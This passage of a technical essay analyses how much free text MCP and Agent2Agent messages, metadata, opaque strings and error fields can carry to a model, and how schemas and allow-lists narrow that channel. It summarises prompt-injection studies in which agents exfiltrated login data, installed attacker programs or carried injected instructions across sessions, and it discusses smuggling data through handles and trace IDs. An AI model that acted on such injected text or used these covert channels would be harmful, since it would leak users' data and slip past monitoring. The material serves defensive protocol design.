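That result is less impressive than it looks, because MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools (81%), and flagging every tool would have caught all 95. The study also can't establish a false-alarm rate, since the other 82 tools may be vulnerable too.

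A tool counted as vulnerable if an attacker's text could reach the model in a form that could express an instruction, whether or not a model would obey it, so the figures are not comparable with the success rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoning tests. Zhang and colleagues carried out one attack in full, using a browser tool and a locally hosted agent. When they asked the agent to summarize a web page, it followed an instruction on the page and sent planted login data to an outside server.

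The researchers also read the source code of the 143 flagged tools and found that 132 did not filter external text, five filtered it partially, and six filtered it effectively. The code also ruled out or weakened 38 of MCPSEC's predicted attacks. In 24 of those cases, one reason was that the tool reduced the external content to identifiers, counts or status codes, although developers had generally chosen these narrow outputs for reasons other than blocking attacks. Effective filtering was a reason in only six cases.

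Some tools return free text that the task doesn't need. For example, a Slack tool for changing a user group can, according to its source code, return the group's existing description even if the user changed only the group's name. Someone else may have written that description. A confirmation would be enough here. The researchers advise developers to return only an identifier, count or status when the task needs nothing more.

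It is hard to tell from a tool's description how free-form its output can be. MCPSEC's ratings of whether an output could express an instruction were based only on the tool's description and input schema. They matched human reviewers' ratings 86.7% of the time when the reviewers had the same information, but only 62.9% once the reviewers had read the code. An auditor could tell in advance that the structured content has little room for an instruction if the tool had a closed output schema made of short enums and bounded numbers, but would still need to know whether the client also gives the model the result's text.

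## Text, file and data parts in Agent2Agent messages

Unlike an MCP tool, a skill in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) can't declare a schema for its output, so agents exchange their questions, answers and finished work in general-purpose containers called parts. A part can hold text, a file, the address of a file or any JSON value. Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how a part identifies its type of content but puts almost no limits on the content itself.

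### Four kinds of content in one container

Every message and artifact must have at least one part, and there is no maximum. Google Cloud's reference gives a part these fields, shown here with their JSON names:

| Field | Type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | String | Text |
| `raw` | Bytes | A file |
| `url` | String | The address of a file |
| `data` | Any JSON value | Structured data |
| `filename` | String | An optional name, such as `document.pdf` |
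| `mediaType` | String | An optional format label, such as `image/png` |
| `metadata` | JSON object | Optional extra information |

A part must contain exactly one of `text`, `raw`, `url` and `data`. A receiver can therefore reject a part that has both text and data, or one that has only a filename.

Earlier versions had three types, TextPart, FilePart and DataPart, each with a `kind` field that identified it. Version 1.0 merged them into one type, which *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists as the most significant breaking change for developers. A data part used to look like `{"kind": "data", "data": {"crates": 12}}`. Now it looks like `{"data": {"crates": 12}, "mediaType": "application/json"}`, and a program identifies the kind of content by checking which field is present.

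A2A Protocol lists better type safety in strongly typed programming languages as one reason for the change. The change helps a program tell a file from text, but it doesn't restrict what either contains. In the official software kit for Go (pkg.go.dev's *a2a*, 2026), a data part has a single field of type `any`, which accepts any value.

The merger also loosened two fields. `data` used to require a JSON object but now accepts any JSON value, so `{"data": "Any sentence can go here."}` is a valid data part. This adds little room for free text, because the old object could already contain prose. `filename` used to apply only to files but can now accompany any part, so a sender can attach a filename of any length to a data part that contains only numbers. If the host passes filenames to its model, the model will receive free text along with the numbers.

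### What each kind of content can carry

The protocol sets no maximum length for text. It recommends that agents limit the size of messages and files but gives no figures. A limit of 10,000 printable ASCII characters would still allow about 65,700 bits of information, enough for several pages of instructions.

Raw bytes can hold any file, and a 5-megabyte PDF can carry up to 40 million bits. In one of the A2A Protocol's examples, a client sends a PNG image and asks an agent to highlight the faces. The part's type doesn't ensure that the bytes are an image, so the specification recommends that agents check file types and reject unexpected ones. That check could catch a program labeled as a PNG, but not a written instruction shown in a real PNG.

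In the same example, the agent returns the finished image's address instead of the image. Addresses are convenient for large files. Google Cloud's *Part* describes the older format, in which small files can also be sent directly as bytes. But a URL, like an MCP resource link, leaves the content outside the message, where it can change after someone inspects it. The server could give a security scanner a harmless file and later give the agent a different one. Parts have no field for a file's size or hash, so the receiver can't tell from the standard fields whether it has downloaded the file the sender meant. The receiver should download the file once, inspect it and give the model that same copy.

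Fetching a file can also leak information, because whoever runs the server hosting it sees the full URL. An agent that has read a prompt injection could put private data in a URL, and the other agent would send that data to the server by opening the URL. The specification requires implementations to validate file references to prevent server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider gets a server to fetch a URL on its own private network. This protects the private network, but a public URL can pass the check whatever the file contains.

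A data part is structured only in its syntax. A JSON parser can find each field and determine whether its value is a string or a number, but the core protocol has no schema for the fields, so a sender can name a field `price` and fill it with a paragraph.

### What media types settle

A client can use the `acceptedOutputModes` list in its request to specify which media types it will accept in the response. The agent should tailor its output to this list but doesn't have to. Agents list their input and output types in their Agent Cards.

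This negotiation covers only how to parse a part. If the restaurant in the earlier examples accepts only `application/json`, the supplier can still send free text inside a JSON string.

The specification's own example of structured data is even looser. A client asks for a list of open IT tickets and includes a JSON Schema in the metadata. The agent replies with a text part that contains a JSON array as a string and has no media type. The client has to recognize that the text is JSON, parse it and run its own validator. Even then, the schema would barely limit the reply, because it describes two fields, a ticket number and a description, as plain strings and doesn't require either field or forbid others.

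Two A2A errors deal with content that doesn't fit:

| Error | What it can reject | What it can't reject |
|---|---|---|
| `ContentTypeNotSupportedError` | A PDF sent to an agent that accepts only JSON | A page of instructions labeled as JSON |
| `InvalidAgentResponseError` | A task without an ID, or a part with both text and data | A false weather forecast, or an order confirmation without a price |

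The content-type error depends on a label that the sender writes and can omit. To exclude text parts, an agent should check for the `text` field itself, because a text part can also be labeled `application/json`.

The response error covers only violations of the protocol's own rules, which don't define what a forecast or a confirmation must contain. Its HTTP status code is 500, which means an internal server failure. This suggests that the responding side is supposed to report its own mistake. A hostile agent wouldn't do that, so the client's software has to check the response.

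Implementations should also ignore fields they don't recognize, so that older software can handle messages from newer versions. An extra field called `advice` is therefore not an error. Software that converts a message to the declared types will normally discard the field, but a host that gives its model the original JSON will pass it on.

### Status messages, streamed updates and history

A2A does have some closed fields, which ordinary software can act on without a model. A task's state must be one of nine values, so it can carry at most 3.2 bits. A message's role has three possible values, including "unspecified", so it can carry at most 1.6 bits. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for tasks in the nonexistent state `TASK_STATE_RUNNING`, and the server rejects the request and lists the valid states.

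However, a task's status can also include a message with its own parts. One example pairs the working state with the text "Processing your document analysis...", but the agent could have written anything there. The client's software can detect from the state `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` that the agent needs something, but the details are in the message, so the host usually has to show that message to its model or to the user.

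An agent can also stream parts to a client by sending an artifact in pieces. One flag marks a piece to be added to the earlier ones, and another marks the last piece. A JSON Schema validator needs the complete document, so the host has to hold back the pieces until the last one arrives. If it passes them to the model immediately, the model will read them before the validator has checked them.

Task history is a list of earlier messages, which the client can leave out by setting `historyLength` to zero. The history is an incomplete record for auditors because the agent decides which messages to keep. `SendMessage` has no similar setting for leaving out the status message. A list of tasks omits their artifacts by default but can still include their status messages. To keep the text of status messages from the model, the host has to remove it after it arrives.

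A2A Protocol recommends that agents put results in artifacts and use messages for conversation, but an agent may answer a simple request with a message alone. Before version 1.0, agents also commonly returned a finished task's results in its status message. A client that validates only artifacts can therefore miss part of the answer or pass unchecked message text to its model.

### A purchase order in three versions

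Suppose the restaurant's agent orders tomatoes from the supplier's agent, and the supplier wants to limit what the order can convey to its model. The simplest version is a text part:

`{"text": "Please send 12 crates of plum tomatoes in 6 days. We can pay up to $18 a crate."}`

The restaurant could send the same order as data:

`{"data": {"product": "plum tomatoes", "crates": 12, "days": 6, "maxPrice": 18}, "mediaType": "application/json"}`

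For the third version, the two companies agree on a closed schema in advance. It requires four fields:

| Field | Permitted values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `product` | 200 codes from the supplier's catalog | 7.6 |
| `crates` | Whole numbers from 1 to 50 | 5.6 |
| `daysAhead` | Whole numbers from 1 to 30 | 4.9 |
| `maxDollarsPerCrate` | Whole numbers from 1 to 100 | 6.6 |

The order is then:

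`{"data": {"product": "T-102", "crates": 12, "daysAhead": 6, "maxDollarsPerCrate": 18}, "mediaType": "application/json"}`

The schema allows 200 × 50 × 30 × 100 = 30 million different orders, so each one can carry 24.8 bits. The three versions compare as follows on the four conditions for a limit that holds:

| Condition | Text | Data | Data under the agreed schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Met, if the model reads only `text` | Not met, because no schema describes the fields | Met, if the model reads only the four values |
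| Narrowness | Not met | Not met | Met, at 24.8 bits |
| Enforcement | Only a check that the value is a string | Only a check that the value is JSON | Met, if the supplier's host validates the order |
| Fixed meaning | Not met | Not met | Met, if both companies agree on the definitions in advance |

Text parts do better on coverage than plain data parts because the `text` field has a declared type, while the `data` field is untyped. This makes no practical difference, since either field can hold a page of instructions.

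Plain data is still more useful than text to ordinary software. The supplier's ordering program can read the number of crates without a model. If that program is the only reader, it will also ignore an extra field called `note`. A host that gives the whole object to a model loses this protection, because the model also reads `note`. Plain data can also be ambiguous. `maxPrice` could mean $18 for the whole order or $18 per crate, in which case the order could cost $216.

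The third message looks almost the same as the second because A2A has no core field that identifies the schema for a data part. The supplier's host has to determine which schema applies from a contract or an extension (a named addition to the protocol). It also has to run the validator and keep the rest of the message, including other parts, filenames and metadata, away from the model.

The agreed schema also limits the damage from a bad order, since the most expensive valid order is 50 crates at $100 each, or $5,000. Someone who has injected instructions into the restaurant's agent could still place that order, and could repeat it unless another program limits the total. The companies can extend the schema for cases they foresee. For example, a required true-or-false field for whether the restaurant accepts a substitute would add only 1 bit.

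The supplier's reply needs a schema too. If the supplier confirms the order in a free-text status message, the restaurant's model is as exposed to that text as the supplier's model was to the text order.

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of threats to AI agents, recommends strict schema validation against prompt injection in A2A and other protocols. It also recommends that each agent validate independently, to counter injections that spread from one agent to the next. Of the three purchase orders, only the one with an agreed schema contains much that a validator can check.

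### Opaque agents and open parts

A2A's designers made opacity a guiding principle so that agents could cooperate without revealing their internals. The supplier can keep its pricing rules secret, and the restaurant doesn't need to know which model or software the supplier uses. A2A is also meant to support many kinds of content, including audio, video, forms and embedded interfaces. Open parts suit both goals because the protocol's designers don't have to know what an agent does or might send.

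However, an agent can hide its internals without using open messages. An online shop hides its warehouse software from customers and still takes orders through a form with fixed fields. Hidden internals arguably make strict messages more valuable, because a client that can't inspect the other agent has little to check besides the messages it sends. Open parts are easier to justify for requests that nobody foresaw.

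Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, agree that opacity lets companies cooperate and protects their intellectual property. But they warn that a client can't verify what a remote agent does with a task or with the credentials it collects, or whether the artifacts it returns are genuine.

### Attacks on Agent2Agent exchanges

The content of A2A messages has been tested much less than MCP tool descriptions. The most systematic work analyzes the protocol's rules without attacking running agents. Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn the version 1.0 specification into 929 formal statements, and built a model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. They looked for attacks that would still work even if every party followed all the rules and turned on every optional safeguard.

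Five runs produced 17 candidate attacks, and an automated check rejected one. The researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented them. Excluding the duplicate, the system's precision was 73.3% (11 of 15). Claude Opus 4.6, working from the specification alone, proposed nine attacks in two runs, and none passed the same checks.

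One of the confirmed attacks uses `contextId`, an identifier that groups related tasks and messages into one conversation:

1. The restaurant has an ongoing conversation with the supplier's agent, which remembers prices and approvals from earlier tasks.
2. Another customer, with a valid account of its own, sends a message containing the restaurant's `contextId`.
3. The supplier's agent starts a new task in that conversation, and its answer to the other customer can draw on the restaurant's history.
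4. The other customer's message stays in the history, where it can influence the agent's later replies to the restaurant.

Free-text parts make both halves of this attack worse. If the supplier's replies could contain only one of four stock levels, each reply could leak at most 2 bits of the restaurant's history. If orders had to follow the agreed schema, the other customer couldn't plant a written instruction. But restricting the parts wouldn't fix the underlying problem that the protocol doesn't tie a context to the client that created it. Lotfi and colleagues propose that agents record an owner for each context and reject any other client the owner hasn't given access.

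The attacker has to know a valid `contextId`, which is nearly impossible to guess if it is a random UUID but could leak through a log. The specification also requires servers to check authorization on every request, though each agent defines its own authorization rules. Lotfi and colleagues interpret the mandatory rules as covering only tasks. A developer could protect contexts as well and still comply with the specification, so not every A2A agent is necessarily vulnerable. The researchers reported the problem to the A2A maintainers, who are working with them on a fix.

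In another confirmed attack, a dishonest agent advertises skills it doesn't have, receives tasks containing confidential data and returns made-up artifacts. None of this causes a protocol error, because a false artifact can have the right fields.

The analysis barely covers the content of parts. Of the 406 statements about task execution, 235 concern which fields are required or mutually exclusive. Lotfi and colleagues left these 235 out of their model because those statements don't describe a change of state.

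*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested prompt injection on running agents. The researchers retried earlier injections on an example based on Google's A2A samples, then built a hierarchy of agents using the small model llama3-8b and ran five trials. A variant of the first trial repeated the prompt up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and the model is far weaker than current ones.

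A2A doesn't limit how many messages a client can send, so an attacker can retry a failed injection. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of working, 15 attempts would give a 54% chance of at least one success. Agents can set rate limits, as the specification recommends, but an attacker who sends messages slowly may stay below them.

An attacker may need only one successful injection. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes an attack called A2A-TIBA, in which an injection gets the target agent to install a program that contacts the attacker. The attacker can then send commands and steal data without the agent's further cooperation. Limits on the agent's later messages would come too late, so the first message has to be too narrow to carry the instruction. A sandbox that stops the agent from installing programs or contacting unknown addresses would also help.

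Artifacts can carry an instruction into a later conversation. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes an example outside A2A with two malicious skills, which are sets of instructions an agent loads for particular jobs. The first skill summarizes customer support records and gets the agent to save an upload request in a field of the summary called `handoff_guidance`. In a later session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to a support portal. The second skill tells the agent to carry out the pending actions in that field, so the agent also uploads the data for the attacker.

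Nothing leaves the system during the first session, so a monitor that only looks for data leaks would detect nothing. An A2A data part could hold the same field, because `data` accepts any JSON, but validation against the agreed purchase-order schema would reject the field as undefined. This example makes the strong assumption that the attacker controls both skills. However, a receiving agent that treats such a field as part of its job could make the same mistake without a second malicious skill.

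## Metadata maps, opaque strings and extensions

The purchase-order schema in the restaurant example limits the order itself to 24.8 bits, but it doesn't cover the metadata around the order. An A2A order can include three metadata maps, on the request, the message and the part, and each can hold any JSON. MCP has a similar map called `_meta`. Both protocols also use opaque strings, which only the program that created them is supposed to interpret.

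### Where metadata can go

The Model Context Protocol's type definitions describe `_meta` as a map from names to unknown values. Every request must have one, and results, notifications and individual content blocks can have one. Even `EmptyResult`, a result meant to carry no data, can include `_meta` and any other keys the server adds.

A2A allows metadata on messages, parts, artifacts, tasks, streamed updates, and requests to send a message or cancel a task. It also defines service parameters, a separate map of strings that is normally sent in HTTP headers.

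MCP restricts the names of metadata keys. A key can start with a prefix, usually a reversed domain name such as `com.example/`, and MCP reserves prefixes whose second label is `mcp` or `modelcontextprotocol`. The rest of the name can contain letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and dots. These rules prevent two developers from accidentally using the same key, but they don't set a maximum length. `com.example/any-sentence-can-go-here` is a valid key, so a sender can write text in the key even if the value is `true`. In A2A, a metadata key can be any string.

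### Reserved keys and trace data

MCP reserves some keys for its own use and specifies a type or format for their values. The table leaves out the prefix `io.modelcontextprotocol/`, which most of these keys have.

| Key | Type | What the sender can choose |
|---|---|---|
| `protocolVersion` | String | Any version the server supports |
| `clientCapabilities` | Object | The features and extensions the client supports |
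| `clientInfo`, `serverInfo` | Object | Any name and version text |
| `logLevel` | One of eight levels | 3 bits |
| `progressToken` | String or number | Any value |
| `subscriptionId` | String or number | The ID of the client's earlier request |
| `traceparent`, `tracestate`, `baggage` | Strings in published formats | Identifiers, names and values |

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server must reject a request that lacks a protocol version or a list of capabilities. The names in `clientInfo` and `serverInfo` are optional and unverified, and implementations should not use them for security decisions.

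The three trace keys come from OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software, and let developers follow one request through several programs. In the specification's example, `traceparent` contains a 32-digit trace ID and a 16-digit ID for one step, both in hexadecimal. A sender that chooses these digits instead of generating them randomly can encode 192 bits, or 29 printable ASCII characters.

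`baggage` has much more room, because it holds names and values the sender chooses. A shop might use it to pass a customer number to every program that handles an order. A validator can check that the list is well formed, but it can't tell a customer number from a piece of a stolen document. Programs also forward baggage by design, so the text can reach services the original sender never contacted.

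### Why protocols use opaque strings

An opaque string lets a program give another program some data to return later without explaining the format.

| String | Protocol | Who creates it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cursor` | MCP | Server | Marks the client's place in a long list |
| `requestState` | MCP | Server | Lets a server resume a call after asking for input |
| State handle | MCP | Server | Identifies a stored object, such as a shopping basket |
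| `contextId` | A2A | Agent, or the client if the agent allows it | Groups messages into a conversation |
| `tenant` | A2A | Agent | Routes requests when several agents share an address |

A sample cursor in the MCP documentation is `eyJwYWdlIjogMn0=`, which is Base64 for `{"page": 2}`. Clients treat the cursor as opaque and don't rely on this format, so the server can switch from page numbers to another system without breaking them.

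`requestState` also lets a server handle an interrupted call without storing anything. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives the example of a tool that asks for confirmation before it deletes three files:

1. The server returns the question along with a string that records the current step, the files and the operation.
2. The client asks the user, then repeats the call with the answer and the unchanged string.
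3. Any copy of the server can read the string and finish the job.

The server could instead store the details and send only a reference, but then every copy of the server would need access to the same storage.

A dishonest client could edit the string to skip the confirmation and delete a different file. Servers therefore have to detect tampering if the string affects permissions, access to data or business logic. MCP's Python SDK goes further and encrypts the string by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*. It also ties the string to the original request and, if the user is logged in, to that user. The string expires after ten minutes by default.

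Encryption protects the server, but it also prevents a gateway between client and server from reading the string. Three filenames and a copy of a private database would both look like random characters. Model Context Protocol also forbids clients to inspect or change the string. A gateway can limit the string's length, but 1,000 characters of Base64 can still carry 6,000 bits.

This matters less than it might appear from the number, because `requestState` goes back to the server that wrote it and gives that server no new information. The model doesn't need to read it. However, Körbächer warns that general-purpose client code may copy the string into conversations, tool-call records or logs. A hostile server could exploit this by putting a plain-text instruction in the string, which a careless client might then show to the model. Körbächer recommends testing how each client behaves.

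### State handles in the model's context

Before the 2026-07-28 revision, an MCP server could use a session to store a shopping basket between calls. The session ID traveled in an HTTP header, so it didn't need to be in the model's context. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) found that session length varied by client. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one until the user closed the application.

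Alexander's proposal, now part of MCP, removed sessions, so servers now use handles such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. Several subagents can share one basket while each uses its own browser, which a single session couldn't support. The Agentic AI Foundation also considers it an advantage that the model can see a handle and pass it between tools.

The change moved an opaque string from a header into tool results and arguments, which the model reads and writes. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs and subagents' prompts. A handle is a good way to smuggle data through a model because the model has to copy it exactly. Models often reword other text that they pass on, which would damage a coded message.

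Short handles carry less data but are easier to guess. Six random lowercase letters or digits, as in `bsk_a1b2c3`, carry 31 bits. That may be enough if the server checks the user's identity on every call. For servers without a login, Alexander recommends at least 128 bits of randomness, because anyone who has the handle can use the basket. (One of Alexander's examples, the version-4 UUID, falls slightly short at 122 bits.)

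A host could store the long handle and show the model a short number instead, but it would first have to identify which strings are handles, and MCP has no type for them. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could add an annotation or a shared schema definition to mark them.

Alexander used a language model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers and found that 90% didn't use session IDs in their own code and only 2.5% used them to store application data. The TypeScript software kit doesn't switch to the new revision automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, so some servers may keep using sessions for a while.

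### Whether the model reads metadata

A prompt injection in metadata can work only if a model reads the metadata. The core MCP and A2A specifications leave it to the host whether to pass metadata to a model, so the risk depends on the product.

ChatGPT hides a tool result's `_meta` from the model but shows it some other metadata. A server can attach an `openai/widgetDescription` key to an interface, and ChatGPT shows its text to the model when the interface loads. OpenAI's documentation gives no maximum length for this description, though it limits two status messages, such as "Searching…", to 64 characters each.

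According to *MCP Apps*, the bug report about Cursor removing metadata, the MCP Apps extension also describes result metadata as "not intended for model context". Claude Desktop and VS Code passed the same metadata to the interface. Another developer reported in *ChatGPT MCP Apps bridge drops custom _meta*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that ChatGPT also dropped custom keys before they reached the interface, contrary to its documentation. These are individual reports, and the companies may have fixed the problems. But if a host drops metadata that an interface needs, the developer may move the data into structured content, where many models will read it.

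A2A's documentation doesn't give hosts a similar rule. In one example, a client asks an agent to "Find restaurants near me" and puts the user's latitude and longitude in the metadata. The agent's developer could send the coordinates straight to a search program or include them in the model's prompt, and the client's message would be the same in both cases.

Metadata can also carry private information from the client to the server. ChatGPT can send the user's approximate location, language, and anonymized user and conversation IDs with a tool call. OpenAI's documentation includes a café-recommendation tool that takes no arguments but reads the user's city from `_meta`. An auditor who checks only the arguments would see an empty object and could wrongly conclude that the server received no personal data.

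The software's developer can put anything in this channel, but a model normally can't write to it. In function calling, the model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the client adds the metadata. A prompt-injected model therefore can't hide a password in `_meta` unless the client copies model output there or lets the model write its own requests in code.

### How extensions work

Extensions are the official way to give metadata and data parts agreed contents. The two protocols handle them similarly:

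| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A prefixed name, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks` | A URI, such as `https://example.com/extensions/geolocation/v1` |
| How the parties declare support | Client and server list it in their capabilities | The agent lists it in its Agent Card, and the client names it in a header |
| Making it mandatory | The server rejects a request that needs it if the client hasn't declared support | The Agent Card sets `required` to true |
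| What it can add | `_meta` keys and new result types | Typed metadata on messages and artifacts |

An A2A extension's entry in the Agent Card has a free-text description and a `params` field that accepts any JSON object. An agent can therefore send untyped content in this entry before the first message.

The `required` flag determines whether a client can use the agent without the extension. If the flag is true and the client hasn't declared support, the agent must return an error. If the extension is optional and the agent doesn't support the version the client requests, the agent should continue without it. A restaurant that relies on an optional extension to keep orders narrow could then receive ordinary free text, so its own host has to reject replies that don't use the extension.

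A2A's specification calls extension metadata "strongly typed", but its two main examples differ greatly in how much information they can carry. The geolocation extension includes a latitude and a longitude. If its schema limited both to four decimal places, they could carry 42.6 bits in total. The citation extension's titles, authors, web addresses and quoted passages are all strings. Even if agents agree that `relevantText` contains a quotation from a source, one can still write an instruction there.

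Extensions can also add new kinds of message. The 2026-07-28 revision moved MCP's experimental tasks feature from the core protocol into an extension, according to Model Context Protocol. A reviewer who has read only the core specification therefore doesn't know everything two programs can exchange.

### A2UI and user interfaces

A2UI is a format from Google that lets an agent describe a user interface as JSON. A2A agents can use it through an extension that puts the description in data parts. If the supplier's agent wants the restaurant's manager to choose a delivery date, it can send a list of components, such as a text label, a date picker and a button, and the restaurant's app draws them with its own code.

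The app draws only components from a catalog it supports, so the agent can't run its own program inside the app or invent a new kind of control. An ordinary data part, by contrast, would allow any JSON structure.

The wording is still free text. The supplier could label a button "Decline" when pressing it accepts an order, or put a prompt injection in a paragraph. The injection matters only if the host also gives the interface's description to a model, but the misleading button can fool the manager either way. A catalog could restrict labels to a fixed list, but the list would have to cover every question an agent might ask.

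### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also works as an A2A extension. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

The sample `IntentMandate` in an early version of AP2 is a data part with typed fields for an expiry time and whether the purchase must be refundable. Its fields for merchants and product codes are empty, so only `natural_language_description` identifies the product: "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". A program could check the expiry time, but a person or a model had to interpret "cool".

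The newer version replaces this with two kinds of signed mandate. A Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase of particular items, and a Payment Mandate authorizes the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they work when the user is away:

1. The shopping agent turns the user's request into constraints, such as a maximum price.
2. The user approves these constraints in an interface that doesn't use a language model, which produces signed "open" mandates.
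3. The agent finds a suitable purchase and signs "closed" mandates for it.
4. The merchant checks the purchase against the Checkout Mandate's constraints, and the payment provider checks the Payment Mandate. Both must use deterministic code, even if they use language models elsewhere.

Anyone who adds a new kind of constraint has to define its type, schema and checking algorithm. The v0.2 specification doesn't list a natural-language description of the user's intent in either mandate. It leaves the full field definitions to separate documents and lets developers add constraints, so some mandates could still contain prose. But deterministic code has to decide whether a purchase is valid, so a sentence like the one about red shoes can no longer be the only test.

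AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives a harder example, in which a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The quantity and price are easy to express as numbers, but "close to the main stage" requires a list of acceptable sections for that venue. The agent still has to interpret the user's words, though the user can review the result before signing it.

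AP2 leaves the contents of the merchant's checkout document open, so a product description the shopping agent reads could contain a prompt injection. The merchant's signature would show who sent the text, but not whether it is safe. If the injection worked, the agent could buy the wrong tickets within the approved sections, but a correct check of the $1,000 limit would block a $5,000 purchase.

### Open maps or allow-lists

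Open metadata maps let developers add features without changing the core protocol. Older software can ignore keys it doesn't recognize, and monitoring tools can follow requests between products from different companies. Developers can also use the maps to try out ideas. For example, OpenAI's key for linking a tool to its visual interface, `openai/outputTemplate`, is now an alias for a standard MCP Apps key. MCP Apps might have taken much longer if each experiment had required a new protocol revision.

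These are good reasons to let the protocols accept new keys, but an individual host can keep an allow-list of permitted keys and discard the rest. A developer could start with the official C# software kit's constants for well-known MCP keys, which are listed in Model Context Protocol's *Class MetaKeys*. ExMCP, an independent software kit, checks that key names follow MCP's rules and validates the reserved fields.

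An allow-list has to restrict values as well as names. A strict gateway for MCP requests could do the following:

- Keep `protocolVersion` and `clientCapabilities`, because requests fail without them, but accept only known versions and features.
- Remove `clientInfo`, which is optional.
- Replace the IDs in `traceparent` with its own random ones and keep a record of which belong together.
- Remove `tracestate` and `baggage`.
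- Remove every other key unless someone has reviewed it and written a schema for its value.

This would preserve basic tracing and compatibility with the core protocol. Developers would lose the information in baggage, and some extensions would stop working until someone added their keys. As the Cursor report shows, users may then find that an interface lacks the data it needs. A bank could reasonably accept these losses, but a developer trying out new tools probably wouldn't.

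A host that only needs to guard against prompt injection can follow a simpler rule of never showing metadata to the model. Other programs can then use the maps freely. The rule doesn't stop a dishonest client from sending private data to a server, so a company worried about leaks still needs the allow-list.

Opaque strings need different treatment, because a gateway can't write a useful schema for encrypted text. It can store each `requestState` or cursor, give the client a short reference, and restore the original string when the client returns the reference. The server receives exactly what it sent, and a client that mistakenly shows the reference to its model reveals only a few bits. But the gateway has to store data for every unfinished call, which brings back some of the stored state that MCP's designers removed.

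## Error messages

An MCP tool's output schema doesn't limit its error messages. Even if a schema allows only the four stock levels from the restaurant example, the server can still send the model a page of text by reporting that the call failed. Agent2Agent (A2A) errors have more structure, but each one includes a free-text message.

### Protocol errors and tool execution errors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for example because it called a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error means the server accepted the request but the tool couldn't complete it, perhaps because an outside service was down.

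A protocol error takes the place of a result and has three fields:

| Field | Type | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `code` | Integer | Some ranges are reserved |
| `message` | String | Should be one concise sentence |
| `data` | Any JSON value | None for most errors |

The current revision of Model Context Protocol uses eight error codes, five from JSON-RPC and three of its own. If a client accepted only these, the code field would carry 3 bits. But the protocol also lets developers define their own codes outside the reserved ranges and sets no limit on the number of digits.

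Two of MCP's own errors have typed `data`. One lists the capabilities the client failed to declare, and the other lists the protocol versions the server supports. The client's software can use these lists to fix the request without calling a model. For most other errors, the sender decides what `data` contains.

A tool execution error is an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in its `content`. Clients should pass these errors to the model so it can correct itself. They may also pass on protocol errors, although according to the MCP specification these are less likely to help the model recover. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the guide to the official TypeScript SDK, assumes that the model never sees a protocol error, whereas the specification allows it.

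Invalid arguments can cause either kind of error. Suppose a model calls `get_weather`. If `arguments` is a string instead of an object, the server returns a protocol error. If `arguments` is an object but `location` is a number, the server returns a tool execution error with an explanation for the model. A failed type check therefore produces more free text for the model, unless a strict mode prevents the invalid call.

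The specification used to be ambiguous about invalid arguments. The GitHub user fredericbarthelet (2025) proposed the current rule in *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* after seeing the code editor Cursor repeat the same rejected call three times. The call was rejected because it contained a date in the past, but the model never received that explanation. The proposal predicted that more tasks would succeed under the new rule but gave no measurements.

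The server's developer may not have written the text of an error. If a tool's code throws an exception, the TypeScript kit copies the exception's message into the result. That message could come from a database or another company's software, and it could quote stored data. An example in the kit's guide responds to a request for a missing note by listing the IDs of the notes that do exist. If strangers can choose those IDs, a stranger could put an instruction in one. The kit also skips output-schema validation for every result with `isError` set to true.

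### Typed details in A2A errors

An A2A error has a machine-readable code, a human-readable message and an optional list of detail objects. Each object must have an `@type` key that specifies its type. In the specification's example, a client sends a message with no parts. The resulting error includes a `google.rpc.BadRequest` object, which contains the name of the faulty field, `message.parts`, and a short English sentence describing the problem.

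The type requirement rules out some errors that MCP allows. The details can't be a bare sentence or an unlabeled object, and a client can discard any object whose type it doesn't recognize. But a sender can invent new types, and even the standard ones accept a lot of text. A2A Protocol recommends using types that Google has already defined, including these:

| Detail type | Most restricted field | Fields that accept free text |
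|---|---|---|
| `BadRequest` | `reason` | `field`, `description`, translated message |
| `ErrorInfo` | `reason` | `domain`, metadata values |
| `QuotaFailure` | The quota, a 64-bit integer | `subject`, `description` and others |
| `RetryInfo` | How long to wait before trying again | None |

A `reason` should have at most 63 characters, all capital letters, digits or underscores. That still allows about 328 bits, enough for an instruction of roughly ten words. The limit is only a recommendation, since the field's declared type is an ordinary string.

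A2A's own errors are much narrower because their `reason` is one of nine names, such as `TASK_NOT_FOUND`. It carries at most 3.2 bits if the client checks it against the list. When A2A runs over plain HTTP, agents must include this reason because several errors share an HTTP status code. A client could act on the reason alone and ignore the message.

These typed errors mainly cover problems with the request, such as a missing task or an unsupported file format. Under Google Cloud's definitions, an agent that accepts a request and then fails to do the work can return a task in the failed or rejected state, with an explanation in the free-text status message. The protocol requires an explanatory message when an agent needs authorization to continue, unless the parties have arranged the details another way.

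### A rejected departure date

In an example from the MCP specification, a tool rejects a departure date with the message that it "must be in the future" and that the current date is 08/08/2025. A fixed schema can't refer to today's date, so the server has to check that the departure date is in the future in its own code.

The server could send the same information as typed data:

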